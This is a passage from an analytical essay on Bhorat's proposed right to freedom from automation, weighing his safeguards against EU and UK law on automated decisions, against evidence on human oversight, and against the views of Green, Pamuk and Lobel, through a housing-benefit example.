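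Losing the ability to judge, the harm that concerns Bhorat, would hurt citizens whether or not software has duties. That harm does not by itself provide the new grounds that Volkov wants, because a government can harm its citizens in this way and still have the right to decide. A council that closes its libraries, for example, may leave voters less able to judge public questions, but the closure can still be legitimate. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* criticises writers on automated decisions for confusing legitimacy with public acceptance, fairness, accuracy or efficiency. Bhorat mostly escapes this criticism because he seldom calls automated decisions illegitimate. To do so, he would need to explain why a government that weakens its citizens' judgment loses its authority over them.

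Bhorat would also need to say who is responsible. Despotism implies a master, who is easy to name in the Amazon warehouse. In the housing office, an official chose the threshold and a contractor built the model, but neither set out to rule the woman's life. Treating despotism as a syndrome lets Bhorat explain how people might become dependent without anyone planning it, but leaves him with no one to hold responsible. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the phrase "governance by no one" for algorithmic rule without reasons, an identifiable author or a real chance of reconsideration.

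A public authority that buys in a system remains formally responsible under the law. But according to *The contractual vacuum*, the authority may then not hold the facts needed to review a decision. The woman could know that the housing office was answerable for her lost rent, but the office might still be unable to tell her why the model had scored her at 87.

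## What safeguards does he propose, and would they work?

Bhorat proposes a right to freedom from automation to address these harms. In the discussion paper, the right would entitle people to alternatives and leverage. He wants it to protect their ability to work, to know and understand the source of the content they consume, and to make their own decisions. He calls the right qualified because nobody could use it to demand a world without machines. He doesn't object, for example, to automating driver's licence renewals.

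He would protect work by requiring firms, or at least paying them, to try every way of saving jobs and wages before they automate. He also wants machine-made content labelled, as food is, so that people know where it came from. He cited a draft of the EU's AI Act as a start. The act has since become law, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with its marking rule.

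Bhorat bases the right on claims that people already make, as well as on state law. For example, when the South African supermarket chain Pick n Pay tried self-checkout tills in 2016, the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott and the company dropped the trial. Bhorat thinks such claims can be socially legitimate before any state enforces them, and that laws like the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognize them piecemeal.

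This explains how a right might arise better than it justifies one. Bhorat writes that a general anxiety about automation creates a legitimate basis for the entitlement, but people can be anxious about harmless things. The Noema essay has a stronger basis, the principle of autonomy that Bhorat says underlies human rights. Some groups also have less leverage than others, and he admits that workers without a union can demand very little. Housing claimants have even less leverage, since a boycott of housing benefit would hurt only them, so they need state law more than the supermarket workers did.

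### Who gets the final say?

Bhorat insists on human alternatives to automated decisions and ways to opt out of them. He also wants channels for challenging these decisions, and he cites British calls for an ombudsman to hear complaints about algorithms in fields from credit scoring to healthcare. His central demand is that people "retain the final say in making decisions that affect them".

In 2017, Bhorat insisted on human judges only at the top of the court system. In the Noema essay, he wants people at the "apex of decisions that materially affect them". Both texts use the word "apex", but in the essay it applies to each important decision instead of to an institution. He does not explain the change, but it is an improvement because it no longer leaves people who can't afford an appeal with only a machine's decision.

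But he doesn't specify which people should have the final say. Read literally, his demand would let the woman in the housing example decide her own claim, and no benefits office could work that way. If he means that some human official must decide, she could try to persuade that official but would have no power over the result. He might also mean citizens collectively, who could vote on whether to use the model at all. His talk of autonomy fits the first reading, his human alternatives and ombudsman fit the second, and his worries about democracy fit the third.

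A human alternative also needs people who can still do the job. If nearly every claimant accepts the automated route, the remaining clerks will see too few files to stay in practice. Bhorat partly anticipates this by making it a policy priority to protect skills and the ability to cope when technology fails. But he doesn't say how many decisions an office would have to leave to people to maintain their skills.

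### Changing who builds and owns the systems

Some of his other safeguards would apply before anyone makes a decision. In the Brookings commentary, Bhorat recommends that governments fund low-code and no-code tools and buy them for their own use. These tools let people build software with little or no programming, and he sees them as a modern version of record-playback, the method that left machinists in charge of their machines. He notes that American agencies have already used them for firefighting and for handing out grants. He also wants schools to teach digital skills across subjects, as Finland does with coding, and governments to give tax credits to firms that retrain workers.

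His main commercial example is Shopify, which lets shopkeepers set up and design an online store without writing code but controls the platform the store runs on. In his later article on despotism, Bhorat himself describes this kind of dependence as a loss of ownership. His public example, Estonia's online voting, has a similar limit, because citizens can vote through the system without having a say in how it works. Low-code tools would give clerks real power only if the clerks could also change the rules that matter, such as the threshold of 80.

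In the despotism article, Bhorat therefore also considers ownership. Greater public ownership of technology companies could help people reclaim their tools, but he quotes the writer Jamie Susskind's warning that "sweeping state ownership can lapse into authoritarian dictatorship". He suggests that cooperatives could let the people who depend on a service own and govern it together, or that citizens could be given shares, dividends and votes in technology companies. He thinks none of this would work unless people had better skills, since the most skilled would otherwise end up in control.

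Susskind's warning is especially relevant to a public office. A city that bought the housing model from its contractor would control it, and the city also holds the claimants' files and pays their rent. Ownership would make the city easier to blame but also more powerful, so someone outside the housing office would need to be able to inspect the model.

Bhorat also asks for "meaningful support" for communities that use technology less or have less access to it, but doesn't say what the support should be. He lists ways people resist on their own, including lobbying, hacking and feeding platforms misleading data about themselves, but leaves open whether these are acceptable. Misleading the housing office could be more serious than misleading a social media company, because a claimant who did so could be committing the fraud that the model is meant to detect.

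### What would change for the woman in the housing example?

With her rent due in nine days, the woman would have found some of these safeguards much more useful than others.

| Safeguard | What would change for her | Who would answer for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Human alternative | A clerk would decide her claim and could ask about the second address. | The clerk's office |
| Opt-out | The same, if she knew about the model and opted out in time. | The office, for her claim; nobody new for the model's other errors |
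| Channel of challenge | A person could restore the payment, perhaps after the rent was due. | The office, for the payment; still nobody for the late fee |
| Algorithm ombudsman | An investigator could look for the same mistake in other files. | Whoever the ombudsman found at fault, if the finding had force |
| Human final say | A clerk would have to approve the suspension first. | The clerk on paper, even without knowing the reason for the score |
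| Low-code tools and training | Clerks could correct the rule on second addresses, if they had permission. | The office, which could no longer blame a contractor |
| Public or cooperative ownership | The city, or a body that included tenants, could change the model. | The new owner |
| Support for communities with little access | An adviser could help her appeal quickly. | No change |

The safeguards that would come early enough to save her rent mostly leave the model unchanged, while those that would change it could take years. The office could instead keep paying until a person had heard her side. This simple remedy would help her more than most of those Bhorat lists, but he leaves it out. It would cost the city some money when the model was right. He also doesn't say who should pay for losses that remain after a decision is corrected.

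### What the law already requires

Bhorat regards Article 22 of the GDPR as perhaps the most sophisticated legal treatment of the matter. It covers only decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The housing decision clearly qualified, because no one opened the file. If a clerk had weighed the score alongside other evidence, the article would not have applied. An office therefore has a reason to put a person at the end of the process and call the decision human. European regulators advise that a token gesture by a person does not exempt a decision from the article.

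The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to evade in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a bank that refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a contractor that scored tenants for a housing office could fall under Article 22 even if a clerk signed the letters. It would also be harder for the contractor and the housing office to blame each other.

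Article 22 has three exceptions, which Lobel (2024) describes as narrow in *Automation Rights*. A fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The second exception matters most to public offices. A legislature could allow a housing office to stop payments automatically, provided that the law included suitable safeguards. So Article 22 does not give the woman a firm right to a human decision. The second exception also seems broader than Lobel suggests, because the body that wants to automate belongs to the same state that writes the exception.

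She would have a better claim to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company had to explain in understandable terms how it had actually used the customer's personal data to reach its result, and a complex formula was not enough. If it claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the customer's interests against the company's. The housing office could no longer write only that it had suspended her benefit "following a review".

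Britain has moved in the other direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by machine if they tell the person, hear her objections, and let her contest the decision and have a human step in. The old restrictions survive mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. The act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful" human involvement, which addresses the problem of the clerk who merely signs. But a human would step in only after the machine had stopped the woman's money.

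The EU may loosen its own rule, Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to digital laws. The new version would list when automated decisions are allowed, and a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The contract change would matter more to banks than to a benefits office, which would rely on a law rather than a contract to justify automated decisions.

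The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, seemed unwilling to accept the change to Article 22. An early Council text appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament expected to settle its own in February. The two can start negotiating only once Parliament has done so, so the existing article was still in force in December 2026.

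The AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, including those used to decide on public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Rijo reports that a companion law has already delayed these obligations from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Do human overseers catch the machine's mistakes?

These laws are based on the assumption that a person who checks a machine will notice when it is wrong. The American scholar Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. People often defer to an algorithm's bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they are often wrong. Green also argued that requiring oversight can do harm, because it helps an agency justify using a bad system and makes the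 overseer easy to blame.

He would make agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public could then review the agency's justification. The housing office would have to test whether clerks could spot the claimant who had been nursing her mother, rather than just assure the council that a clerk reviewed every suspension.

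An experiment published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports Green. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination, and in interviews some said they put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The participants were not public officials, but a clerk whose manager wants to cut fraud is under similar pressure.

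Other evidence is more favourable to human decision-makers. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Imai and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Wisconsin trial that gave judges the Public Safety Assessment, the tool Bhorat discussed in 2017, in a random selection of bail cases. The tool's recommendations did not make the judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judges with the algorithm would have made those decisions worse. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk cites research that found racial disparities in the predictions of Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. Staff reduced those disparities because they mistrusted the tool.

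People can correct a machine, but putting them in charge of its output does not ensure that they will. The Allegheny staff had their own view of the families and were willing to act on it. That is close to what Bhorat means by practical judgment, and an office that wants useful overseers may have to protect that judgment deliberately.

### Pamuk's public justification

Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, doubts that explaining individual decisions gives people enough power. One popular kind of explanation describes what would have changed the result. For example, the housing office could tell the woman that she would have scored below 80 without the second address. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice suggested that this kind of explanation might be sufficient.

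She could use that in an appeal. But other claimants would learn not to register a second address, even when they had one, and perhaps not to move in with a sick parent. Pamuk argues that such explanations help people get what they want by getting them to adapt to the system, which increases the state's power over how they live. Publishing the technical details isn't enough either, because most citizens would need experts to interpret them, and those experts often come from the company that built the system.

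Instead, she wants officials to justify the whole system to the public. They would have to explain its purpose, their choice of target and how they traded one kind of error against another. They would also have to show which groups gain and lose. For the housing model, the council would have to defend the threshold of 80. Citizens could then criticise that choice in hearings, protests or elections without understanding the model's calculations.

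Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that predicted British students' A-level grades when their exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Almost 40% received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Explaining each grade separately would have hidden that pattern. When the government explained its choices, the public could see how trying to prevent grade inflation had produced the result. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. Pamuk says the algorithm was legal, so a court might not have helped.

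This provides much of the democratic accountability that Bhorat's safeguards lack, but it would do little to help the woman before her rent was due. Pamuk accepts that it also needs an attentive public and effective ways to punish officials. The A-level students were numerous, angry and easy to sympathise with. People suspected of benefit fraud might have fewer defenders, and they would still need an individual right to challenge a decision.

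### Lobel's right to automation

Lobel, an American law professor, thinks the debate is biased towards people. She proposes a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, where machines do better than humans. She thinks the law should sometimes even forbid human intervention. Before choosing, she argues, a government should compare machines and people on performance, reach, explainability, ease of detecting failures, ability to improve and legal liability.

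One of her examples is aviation. Aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if they use autopilot and their instruments are accurate enough. Another is clearing criminal records. Many people who are entitled to a clean record never get one because they have to apply, and an automated system could do it for them. A city might similarly find tenants who qualify for housing benefit but have never claimed it.

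Such cases show a gap in Bhorat's work, since the right he proposes protects people only from too much automation. Slow or biased officials can also deprive a person of control over her life. If clerks wrongly stopped twice as many payments as the model did, requiring clerks to decide would harm honest tenants.

But Lobel's comparison works best when everyone agrees on the goal. Pilots and passengers both want to avoid a collision. A housing office has to balance wrongful suspensions against missed fraud, and reducing one may increase the other. Someone has to decide how to weigh the two errors before anyone can say that the machine does better. Lobel also leaves out a drawback in the aviation example that Bhorat describes, which is that pilots' skills fade.

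### A reply on Bhorat's behalf

Bhorat has not answered Green, Pamuk or Lobel in these texts. The following reply is a reconstruction from his own premises.

Bhorat could say that Green's evidence concerns a kind of automation rather than a human alternative to it. Under his broad definition of automation, a clerk who starts with a score of 87 and decides whether to approve it is already part of an automated process. In a real human alternative, the clerk would read the file and hear the claimant before seeing any score. The office would have to handle enough cases this way to keep its clerks in practice, and could compare their decisions with the model's to learn which made more mistakes.

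Bhorat could reply to Lobel that the right is qualified. Automation that grants or renews a benefit seldom takes anything from the person, so an office could use it freely, but a decision to stop someone's income would need a human unless that person chose the machine. He would then accept Lobel's right to demand automation but reject her proposal to forbid human intervention. Pamuk's public justification could add collective control, which an individual right can't provide.

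This version would be more expensive than putting a clerk at the end of the process, and some claimants would face prejudiced clerks. It would also need two rules that Bhorat never wrote. Payments would continue until a human made the decision, and the office would have to compensate people for its errors, whoever built the model.
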